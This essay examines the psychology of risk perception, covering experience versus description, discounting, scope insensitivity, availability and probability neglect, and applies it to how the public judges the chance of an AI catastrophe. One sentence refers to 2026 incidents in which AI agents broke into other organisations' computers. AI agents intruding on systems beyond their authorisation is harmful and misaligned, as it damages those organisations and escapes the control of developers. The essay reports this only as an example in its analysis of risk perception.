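Telling people the chance of a disaster over 25 years instead of one might get them to take it more seriously. But Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, said the effect might not last. There is some evidence that people who face a risk repeatedly, and see what happens each time, ignore the probabilities they have been told.

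People usually give small probabilities too much weight when they only hear or read the odds. This is a central claim of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. In the theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people give a 1 percent chance of a loss a weight of about 4 percent.

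*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found the opposite when people had to discover the odds for themselves. The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

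In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who pressed the buttons, most of whom risked the rare, larger loss. Across six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average differed between the two groups by a mean of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if those who pressed the buttons gave rare events too little weight.

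Much of this happened because students stopped sampling too soon. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a probability of 10 percent has a 48 percent chance of not appearing in seven draws. Even people who see a rare event tend to see it too seldom. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from such a gamble, the event should appear twice on average, but about 392 people will see it once or never and 323 will see it three times or more. In the experiment, 78 percent of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the event was bad, 92 percent of these participants chose the gamble that contained it, compared with 50 percent of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

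This finding has held up much better than those from the insurance games. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found a robust difference between choices about described gambles and choices about experienced ones, although its size depended on the structure of the problem. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicts.

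A lifetime is also a small sample. An event with a 1 percent chance each year does not happen in about 74 percent of 30-year periods (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Suppose a 30-year-old starts out thinking that a yearly chance of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent are equally likely. Thirty years without the event should lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 43 percent, which is far too little to justify concluding that the danger isn't real.

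People who have never experienced a flood can learn from others who have. If 100 towns each have an independent 1 percent chance of flooding every year, at least one will almost certainly flood within 30 years. Humanity can't learn about extinction this way, because nobody would be left to remember it. People will always look back on a history without human extinction, however dangerous that history was. The underweighting of rare events therefore seems more likely to be a problem for a single collective catastrophe than for the gambles in which researchers discovered it.

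The record is even less informative for AI. Hertwig's buttons had fixed odds, so the students learned something about the next press from each one. But AI systems have become much more capable, so people can infer little about what stronger systems might do from years in which weaker ones killed nobody.

Smaller disasters can mislead people too. Yudkowsky quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated the size of recent floods as an upper limit. Kunreuther's interviewers met a man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, who had two feet of water in his basement in 1971 and decided he could tolerate that much and the water would probably never get higher. He suffered severe damage the next year and only then wanted insurance. Someone who has only seen AI go wrong when a chatbot gave false answers might similarly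 infer that its failures will probably never get worse.

The difficulty for the argument is that people learn about AI catastrophe from descriptions as well as from uneventful years. They read that some researcher puts the chance at 10 percent, and people tend to overweight odds that are described to them. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a parent who has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination may worry more than a doctor who has rarely seen it happen. The public resembles both, since it has read about an AI catastrophe and has also lived through years without one. The experiments don't establish whether the reading or the experience matters more for AI.

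People can also overestimate rare dangers when they estimate frequencies. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. For example, they wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Yudkowsky cites a follow-up study in which such errors correlated strongly with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths. Newspapers can't report deaths from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, but they can report warnings of one, so people won't necessarily underestimate the risk just because it is rare.

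### Losses that lie in the future

Discounting means giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same one today. At a constant rate of 5 percent a year, a loss 30 years away counts for 23 percent as much as it would now. People's actual discount rates vary with the length of the delay. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 immediately. The median answers were $20 for waiting a month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. With continuous compounding, the discount rate is 120 percent a year for the one-year wait but only 19 percent for the ten-year wait. Even a short delay made the money worth much less to them, but each additional year made less difference.

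Distance also affects how people imagine an event. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman call an event psychologically distant if it is far off in time or space, would happen to other people, or may not happen. They argue that people think about distant events more abstractly. In one of their experiments, participants grouped items for an occasion such as a camping trip. Those who imagined going in several months made fewer, broader groups than those who imagined going the next weekend. People may think about an AI catastrophe in a similarly abstract way, without the details that would make them look up a candidate's policy on it.

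Neither process requires people to misjudge the probability. Mara could keep her estimate at 30 percent and still discount the years she would lose after 50. Delay can therefore lead people to rank the risk too low or do too little about it, but this effect depends on when they expect the catastrophe. Someone who takes the warnings about 2030 seriously has little reason to discount the danger as remote.

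Discounting is also less clearly a mistake here. Thaler's participants were deciding about their own money, which they could have spent or invested in the meantime. Most of the lives at stake in a catastrophe are other people's, and giving their deaths less weight merely because they come later is a moral choice that many philosophers reject. An experiment on preferences for money can show that people may be inclined to make this choice, but not that they make it about extinction.

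### More deaths without more concern

A catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be a million times as deadly as one that killed 8,000, but nobody can be a million times as upset about it. Slovic and colleagues remarked in 1985 that people strongly dislike catastrophic losses of life but are no more moved by a plane crash that kills 500 than by one that kills 300.

In the best-known experiment on this, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people in 1993 how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. A common explanation is that people picture one bird covered in oil and pay according to how bad that makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on what they offer. But each group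 saw only one number, and people usually respond more to numbers when they compare several side by side.

Yudkowsky suggested that people switch to a "different mode of thinking" when they consider extinction or 500 million deaths, a toll far above the tens of millions killed in the deadliest events in recorded history. In this mode, somebody who would never hurt a child says, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive." Yudkowsky thought this was worse than being unmoved. But this was an observation, not an experimental result, and a flippant answer to an abstract question may reveal little about what a person would want if the danger seemed real.

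In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. They did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, although it would prevent every future generation from existing. More people did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Whether the others were mistaken depends on how much the lives of people who don't yet exist should count, which an experiment can't settle.

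Insensitivity to scale applies to a single collective event at least as well as to a flood, because far more lives are at stake. It could lead people to rank AI beside hazards that would kill far fewer. But it can't explain why someone would worry less about AI than about nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could also kill billions. People do still care whether a hazard kills many at once, as their ratings of nuclear power showed.

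### Reactors and dams

Nuclear power is hard to reconcile with this argument. When Slovic and his colleagues collected ratings in the 1970s, a deadly reactor accident was improbable, few people had experienced one, many of its victims would have died of cancer years later, and the death toll could have been enormous. Much the same features supposedly make people neglect an AI catastrophe, yet the League members and the students ranked nuclear power first.

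Slovic and colleagues also wrote in 1985 that people living below large dams generally show little concern about experts' warnings, while others fight plans for a natural gas terminal near their homes even after experts assure them it is safe. A burst dam is a rare disaster that could drown a whole town, so low probability and large scale can't by themselves explain why people fear the terminal and not the dam.

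One difference may be how easily people can imagine the disaster. Slovic and colleagues described nuclear hazards as unusually memorable and imaginable, which they thought blurred the distinction between what is possible and what is probable. People who live below a dam see the same intact wall every day, which may make its failure harder to imagine. Films have shown the public many murderous machines, so an AI catastrophe may be easier to imagine than people's lack of experience with one would suggest, even if few of those films show an AI system designing a pathogen.

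## The case that people overestimate the risk

Nuclear power frightened people who had never experienced a reactor accident. Those who think the public overestimates the risk of AI expect AI to frighten people for similar reasons. An AI catastrophe would be uncontrollable and could kill everyone, including people who had no say in taking the risk. Hazards like this score high on dread risk, and people usually rate them as very risky. AI is also new and poorly understood, although newness alone did little to raise risk ratings in the psychometric studies.

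If people respond to these qualities and not to the odds, they will consider AI very dangerous whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Their worry would not be evidence that the risk is large. If the risk is tiny, as Marcus believes, they will be far more worried than they should be.

Airlie Hilliard, Emre Kazim and Stephan Ledain argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024 that people overestimate the risk. They cited a forecasting tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.38 percent and AI experts put it at 3 percent. They concluded that the threat was low and that so many people feared it because films have shown murderous machines for decades, news reports concentrate on harms and lawsuits, and most people know little about what AI can and can't do.

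They suggested that companies explain and monitor their systems, that governments pass and enforce AI laws, and that individuals take courses and look for positive stories as well as negative ones. Some of these measures would make AI safer, but reading more positive stories would only make people calmer, which is an improvement only if they were too frightened before.

Their article collected no new data, and the figures it cites don't fit its explanation very well. If ignorance of AI caused the fear, the AI experts should have been the calmest, but their estimate was about eight times the forecasters'. (People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks, so this isn't decisive.) The three also saw a sign of mass hysteria in a 2023 open letter in which almost 34,000 people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Stuart Russell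 can hardly have signed it because he didn't understand AI. Worry can also be reasonable at a low probability when billions of people could die, so someone could accept the experts' figure and still be very worried.

### Deaths that make the news

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in 1973. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but a recent disaster or a vivid film also makes an event easy to imagine. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant, as examples.

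Their main evidence was research in which people overestimated how many deaths rare causes produced and underestimated how many common ones did. College students and members of the League of Women Voters judged 41 causes of death. In one version, the researchers told them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other 40 causes. In another, participants saw two causes at a time and said which killed more people, and how many times more.

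The participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed about as many as strokes, which killed 11 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from botulism, tornadoes and pregnancy. The causes they underestimated tended to be undramatic ones that kill one person at a time and that many people survive.

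Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide. People's estimates of how many deaths each cause was responsible for correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported from it. With the true death rates held constant, the correlations rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't prove the papers misled their readers, because editors may also print what readers already consider important.

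Besides availability, people may also overestimate rare causes simply because they guess badly. If the true chance of something is 1 in 10 million, a bad guess has much more room to be too high than too low. The same would be true of AI if the chance of catastrophe were tiny, but not if it were 10 percent, so this reasoning can't show that the chance is tiny.

The researchers also concluded that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows, which is a problem for anyone who wants to warn the public. Their example was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked other scientists to postpone some of these experiments, in case a new organism escaped and spread disease. According to a 1978 account by Rosenberg that Slovic and his colleagues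 quote, people at first praised the group for being responsible. As the debate became heated, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and eventually they vilified the scientists whose caution had started the debate. Leading researchers soon regretted mentioning the risk.

AI researchers have also raised the alarm about their own field. If a researcher says there is a 1 percent chance that an AI system will design a deadly virus, her audience may remember the virus but forget how unlikely she said it was.

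Reassuring people may not help either. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) cites studies in which discussing a low-probability risk made people more concerned, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances. It also describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, who gave people conflicting information about a risk, some from government and some from industry. They gave more weight to whichever source said the risk was high. A debate between a worried AI expert and an unworried one might therefore leave the audience more worried than before.

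### Caring about the outcome and not the odds

Sunstein, a law professor, argued that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. It differs from availability, which makes people think a disaster is more probable than it is. Someone who neglects probability may know that a plane crash is extremely unlikely and take the train anyway, overreacting to the risk without overestimating its probability.

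The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

| Outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
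| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Making the penalty 99 times as likely raised the payment 18-fold, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised it by less than 50%.

Sunstein ran a more realistic experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water that gave them either a 1 in 1,000,000 or a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease. With the plain wording, students would pay an average of $71 to remove the smaller risk and $194 to remove the larger one, an increase of 173 percent. With the gruesome wording, the average rose from $133 to $241, or 81 percent.

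This is the pattern Sunstein expected, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The increases were also similar in dollars, with the larger risk adding $123 to the average offer in one case and $108 in the other. The experiment is better evidence that people respond weakly to changes in small probabilities in general, since a tenfold increase in the risk only about doubled the average offer overall. In another study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

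People who responded to AI in this way would want much the same precautions against a 0.01 percent chance of extinction as against a 10 percent chance. They would do too much about the smaller risk, or too little about the larger one, or both. The shock experiment has the same ambiguity. $7 may be too much to pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock, or $10 may be too little to avoid an almost certain one.

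Sunstein recognised that people can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero, as they do in Kunreuther's threshold model. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he recommended drawing attention to the worst case when people are ignoring a danger. So probability neglect explains why some people might be too worried about AI, but it doesn't show that the public as a whole is.

Sunstein made a further exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He thought people might then do well to focus on the worst case and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a reliable probability for extinction through AI, it is hard to accuse people of neglecting that probability. But maximin gives little guidance if every option could end in disaster. Stopping AI research, for example,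 might prevent an AI catastrophe but leave humanity without the means to stop a future pandemic.

Sunstein argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that public fear is harmful even when it is unjustified, and that governments should reduce it if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. In a later book, he proposed giving more authority to experts insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that he had left out how people's cultural values influence what they fear. If they are right, his proposal would override the public's values as well as correct its mistakes.

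### How fear spreads

Availability and probability neglect describe how individuals judge risk. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how a society comes to fear one hazard and ignore another. In their account, as news of a hazard spreads, society can raise the perceived risk (amplification) or lower it (attenuation), much as a stereo receiver strengthens or weakens a signal.

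The process begins with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific report. In the first stage, information about the event passes through what Kasperson and his colleagues call stations, which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends. Each station takes in only part of the information, interprets it (often with mental shortcuts such as availability) and judges what it implies for policy. For example, a newspaper might leave out a scientist's caveats, and its readers might leave out more when they tell their friends. People then compare their views with those of their peers, decide whether to tolerate the risk, and act on that decision.

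Kasperson and colleagues thought that people would become more afraid of a hazard if the information about it was plentiful, disputed by experts, or dramatic, or if it brought powerful associations to mind, such as mushroom clouds in the case of nuclear energy. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days surely frightened people nearby. Even balanced coverage can frighten people, because it keeps the hazard in the news and shows the public that experts disagree.

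In the second stage, political groups take up the issue, people may start avoiding a place or product associated with the hazard, and governments may write new rules. These responses can also affect people and companies that had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, regardless of who made it, fell by more than 25 percent.

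People's responses to a risk can also change the risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Attenuation can happen at the same stations. Kasperson and his colleagues noted that the public showed little interest in some well-documented dangers, such as radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanut butter. People can't worry about everything, but attenuation can also leave them unprotected. An AI company might describe a serious incident as a harmless fault in a test, and people who use its chatbot every day might believe it.

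The framework can therefore explain widespread fear of AI and indifference to it equally well. Kasperson and his colleagues admitted that they didn't yet have a theory of why society amplifies some risks and dampens others. They also denied that there was a "true" risk for social processes to distort, so their framework can't by itself show that a fear is excessive.

### An accident as a warning

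To anyone who judges an accident by its victims, the costly reaction to Three Mile Island looks clearly excessive.

Some risk analysts had proposed judging accidents in roughly that way, with the social cost of an accident depending on the number of deaths raised to some power. With a power of 1.5, an accident that killed 100 people would count as much as 1,000 accidents that each killed one. But an accident that killed nobody would have no cost, whatever the power. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) rejected these formulas in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents* because an accident also matters for what it suggests about future accidents.

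A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that a new kind of reactor is safe, meaning that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. You think there is a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe, meaning that the yearly chance is 1 in 100. If a serious accident happens in the first year, you should become about 84 percent sure that the reactor is unsafe. Your estimate of the chance of an accident the next year should rise about 14-fold, even if nobody died. An accident with a familiar technology, such as a train, should change your mind much less.

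The same reasoning applies to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. How much these incidents should alarm people depends on how likely they would have been even if developers had their systems under control.

People may still learn the wrong amount from an accident, and it is hard to measure how much Three Mile Island changed their minds. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 63 percent of Americans opposed nuclear power in 1980, but that opinion had been turning against it throughout the 1970s. McDaniels (1988) happened to survey perceptions of nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster, and repeated the survey about a month afterwards. He found that attitudes had changed in predictable ways, but his samples were small and he measured only the short-term effect.

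### Excessive by what standard?

The recombinant DNA debate offers only limited evidence that people exaggerate the dangers of new technologies. Researchers now use the technique routinely, including to make insulin, and it hasn't caused the epidemics people feared. But nobody knew this in 1974, when some of the scientists who understood the technique best considered it risky enough to postpone their own experiments, so the fear may have been reasonable at the time. Early laboratories also worked under strict containment rules, and for some experiments they used weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, so their safety record is partly a result of these precautions.

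Without hindsight, critics have to compare the public's fears with expert judgment. Slovic and colleagues warned that experts may be as overconfident as anyone else once they go beyond their data. In one study they describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the right answer, and none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the official study of reactor safety was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Such errors could make an expert's estimate of the risk too high as well as too low.

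Another experiment suggests one reason experts might underestimate a risk. Slovic and his colleagues showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many failures out of 100 each would cause. Students who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have attributed about 47 failures to "all other problems", but their figure was only about twice the first group's. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

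An expert who lists the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and finds each unlikely might likewise give too little weight to any she hasn't thought of. But students who saw the full diagram also thought the car more likely to fail than students who saw a shortened one. Someone who has read many detailed stories about AI disasters may therefore give a higher estimate than someone who has read few, even if the stories contain no new evidence.

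## The case that lay judgments are not estimates of probability

Fischhoff argued in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* (1989) that if engineers and mechanics can misjudge things they know well, an expert's figure is a perception of risk too. He accepted that actual risks exist but wrote that nobody knows what they are, so a dispute between experts and the public is a dispute between two sets of perceptions. Experts need little judgment to check a single study of a familiar kind, and more to infer a chemical's effects on people from animal studies. When there are no credible data, they have only judgment, and estimates of the risk of extinction through AI are close to that case.

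Fischhoff and Slovic also claimed that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk", so their disagreements may not be about a single quantity. If they do, we can't tell from a poll in which most people call AI very risky whether they overestimate or underestimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Deaths and risk

The main evidence is that lay people had a fair idea how many people each of the 30 activities killed, yet their ratings of risk followed those deaths much less closely than the experts' did. The lay ratings were still systematic. *Rating the Risks* reported that four things together predicted the average ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly: how many deaths they expected in a normal year, how many in a disastrous year, how much they dreaded the hazard, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal.

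Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, added fairness and the threat to future generations to the qualities that make up the public's idea of risk. Borrowing a comparison from Dean and Thompson, he likened risk to a game. Many games have opponents or a time limit, but no single feature is common to all of them, and he treated probability as one feature of risk among several. On the traditional view, by contrast, probability and harm are what make something a risk, and a quality such as fairness is incidental.

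Even experts who count only deaths have to decide how to count them. From 1950 to 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Slovic remarked that someone who wants the country to have enough coal will prefer the first measure, while a labour leader may prefer the second. Experts could also count the years of life lost, which gives more weight to a 20-year-old's death than to an 80-year-old's.

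But the two coal figures are facts, and so is the number of people a reactor accident would kill. League members who expected 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year could have been wrong. Their ratings combined values with beliefs about the world, and the beliefs mattered a great deal for nuclear power. Someone who calls AI very risky may likewise have a definite view of how many people it could kill, even if she has no view of how likely that is.

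### A risk that nobody agreed to

Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate question from how large it is. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI, and cites William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk. A climber may willingly take a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but a family may be outraged to face the same chance from explosives their neighbour stores. They would object because the neighbour gets the benefit and exposed them to the danger without asking.

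AI does badly by this standard. Peter Slattery of MIT said in a University of Queensland (2026) news release about the MIT study of AI risks that the public and users suffer most of AI's harms but have limited power to reduce them. One expert commented in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

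Someone who gave up her chatbot would face almost the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as before, so an economist can't infer from her voluntary use of AI that she accepts that risk. Fischhoff discussed the same inference about workers in dangerous jobs. He thought a worker's wage shows what danger she will accept only if she had suitable alternatives and knew how dangerous the job was.

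Suppose a man says that AI is very risky but, when a pollster presses him for a percentage, says he has no idea. He may mean that a few companies are gambling with everybody's lives without asking him, and that he can't stop them. An expert who tells him that the chance is 1 percent rather than 10 hasn't answered this complaint, because he would object to a 1 percent risk as well.

People can also reasonably worry most about a hazard they consider fairly small. Fischhoff's reasons were that the hazard may set an important precedent, may get worse if nobody checks it, or may offer a good chance of doing something about it. All of these could apply to AI. Someone who thinks today's systems couldn't cause a catastrophe may still want strict rules now, before companies build more powerful systems.

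Voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk across the 30 hazards, so the ratings give only limited support to the idea that people call AI risky because nobody consented to it. Mara's father may be unusual in calling AI risky for this reason, though many people could share his complaint.

### An airline's safety record

An Australian survey asked about acceptable risk more directly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 94 percent of 933 respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, put the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He claimed that the risk from AI was at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters, which he compared to five Dreamliners crashing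 every day, and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts.

He said these ratios were based on forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, but he didn't show the calculation. It probably compares expected deaths per year, since 4,000 times 150 is 600,000, and 600,000 deaths a year would fill about five Dreamliners a day. With a 2 percent chance over 75 years, that rate implies an average of 2.25 billion deaths per catastrophe.

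Both ratios are about right if we add the chances of extinction from the forecasting tournament that Hilliard and her colleagues cited. In the calculation below, we assume that the world has eight billion people and that any catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of them.

| Step | Forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2100 | 1.62% | 9% |
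| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 13 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year over 75 years | 578,000 | 4.2 million |
| Ratio to 150 deaths a year | 3,900 | 28,000 |

This may not be exactly how Noetel did it, but it shows how much the ratio depends on extinction. The forecasters gave extinction less than a fifth of the total chance of catastrophe, yet it accounts for 70 percent of their expected deaths.

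The ratio also depends on what we divide by, as it did with coal. On the forecasters' figures, an average person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 14,000 per year. Her chance of dying in a plane crash is 1 in 53 million if we spread the 150 deaths over everyone in the world, including people who never fly, so the ratio is about 3,900. For someone who takes two flights a year, AI is about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying. For a flight attendant who takes 500, it is about four times as dangerous. None of these ratios is wrong, but "4,000 times riskier" partly reflects how little the average person flies, not just how dangerous AI is.

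A more serious difficulty is that the aviation figure is a frequency and the AI figure is a forecast of a single event. Airlines carry passengers on billions of journeys a year, and investigators count the dead. If five Dreamliners crashed today, everyone would know by tomorrow. But forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent think there probably won't be one, and they don't expect about 578,000 people to die in any given year. That number is an average of a very probable zero and an improbable loss of hundreds of millions or billions of lives.

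Averages like this are a normal way to compare risks, and someone choosing how to spend money on safety may need them. But this one is only as accurate as the forecast it uses. If the true chance of catastrophe is a thousandth of the forecast, AI is only about four times as dangerous as flying, and nobody can rule this out by counting past catastrophes.

The wording probably also affects how people respond. Slovic described an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Eighteen percent chose radiation when the researchers gave them the chances of surviving, and 44 percent did when the same figures were given as chances of dying. The effect was as strong for doctors as for everyone else. Someone who hears about five crashes a day will probably be more alarmed than someone who hears of a 98 percent chance of no catastrophe by 2100, although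 both come from the same forecast.

### What the 94 percent meant

The survey result doesn't depend on this arithmetic. If "expect" means "predict", 94 percent of Australians think AI will be at least as safe as flying, and they vastly underestimate the risk by the forecasters' benchmark. If it means "demand", they said how safe AI should be without estimating how safe it is.

Noetel interpreted the airline comparison as a demand for safety, and his other results support that interpretation. Only 23 percent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 83 percent thought regulation was already behind the technology. People with so little confidence in companies and regulators are unlikely to expect AI to be as safe as air travel.

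A separate poll also suggests that the demand doesn't come from a high estimate of the danger. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25 percent of 3,543 Australians said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. If both results hold nationally, at least 69 percent of Australians expect airline-level safety from AI without believing that it could wipe out humanity in that time. They may have smaller harms in mind, or may want any powerful technology to meet a high standard.

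That standard would be extremely strict as a limit on expected deaths. To match the airlines' 150 deaths a year, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have to fall from 2 percent to about 1 in 190,000. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about rare events, no forecaster's record could confirm such a drop. The people surveyed may have been thinking of how aviation stays safe, through testing, inspections and investigations of every crash. Governments could require the same of AI companies without agreeing on a probability. Noetel reported that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting.

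Other questions in the survey did state probabilities. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Half wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of immediate death shortens life by 0.4 years on average, far less than the 20 she would gain. People who refuse this bargain may care about future generations, or think that nobody has the right to accept it on everyone's behalf. They may also doubt that they would get the 20 years, or neglect the probability in the way Sunstein described. Researchers could test whether the number matters by offering the same bargain at 1 percent to some people and at 0.001 percent to others.

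### Deciding with and without the numbers

Governments can't set priorities by consent and fairness alone. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* reports that in 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems, while the public put chemical waste and water pollution first. According to Slovic, most of the agency's budget went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public considered cleaning up the worst sites the most urgent task. Money spent on those sites could not be spent on radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer.

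Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, blamed such priorities on the public's misperceptions and poor grasp of mathematics. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to make regulation more consistent. Slovic agreed that technical analysis was vital but thought that more of it wouldn't resolve conflicts over values or make people trust the regulators. He called defining risk "an exercise in power" because the definition determines which policy looks best. He wanted the public to take part in the analysis as well as the decision.

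The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask why someone wants the waste cleaned up first. A family may want this because a company poisoned their water and should be held responsible, and learning that radon kills more people might not change their minds. That is a judgment about fairness, which a toxicologist has no special authority to overrule. But if they want it because they think the waste kills more people than radon does, they are mistaken, and acting on that belief could lead to more deaths.

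The same applies to Mara's father. He is entitled to object that nobody asked him about AI, and he doesn't need a probability to do so. But if he then votes for a ten-year delay, it matters whether the delay would cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, as assumed in the survey question, or just move the work to less careful companies abroad. He can't work out which is more likely from his objection to the risk.

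## Where AI falls when people rate it beside other hazards

If people see AI as Americans saw nuclear power in the 1970s, then, judging by the psychometric studies, they will call it very risky even if they think a disaster is unlikely. Several research groups have asked people to rate AI, but in very different ways. Some list "artificial intelligence" beside hazards such as vaccination, while others ask about dozens of things AI might do.

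### One entry among 1,004

The longest list is the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) collected the ratings from native English speakers recruited online. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, from −100 to 100, and another 2,360 people rated them on nine scales similar to those of 1978. Each item received about 150 ratings of risk and 47 on each of the nine scales.

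Hussain and his colleagues analysed the list as a whole, and their article doesn't discuss how risky people considered AI or which hazards had similar ratings. They did publish the individual ratings as open data. The last ratings came in on 10 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI's position on this map would be out of date, but it could serve as a baseline for a new survey.

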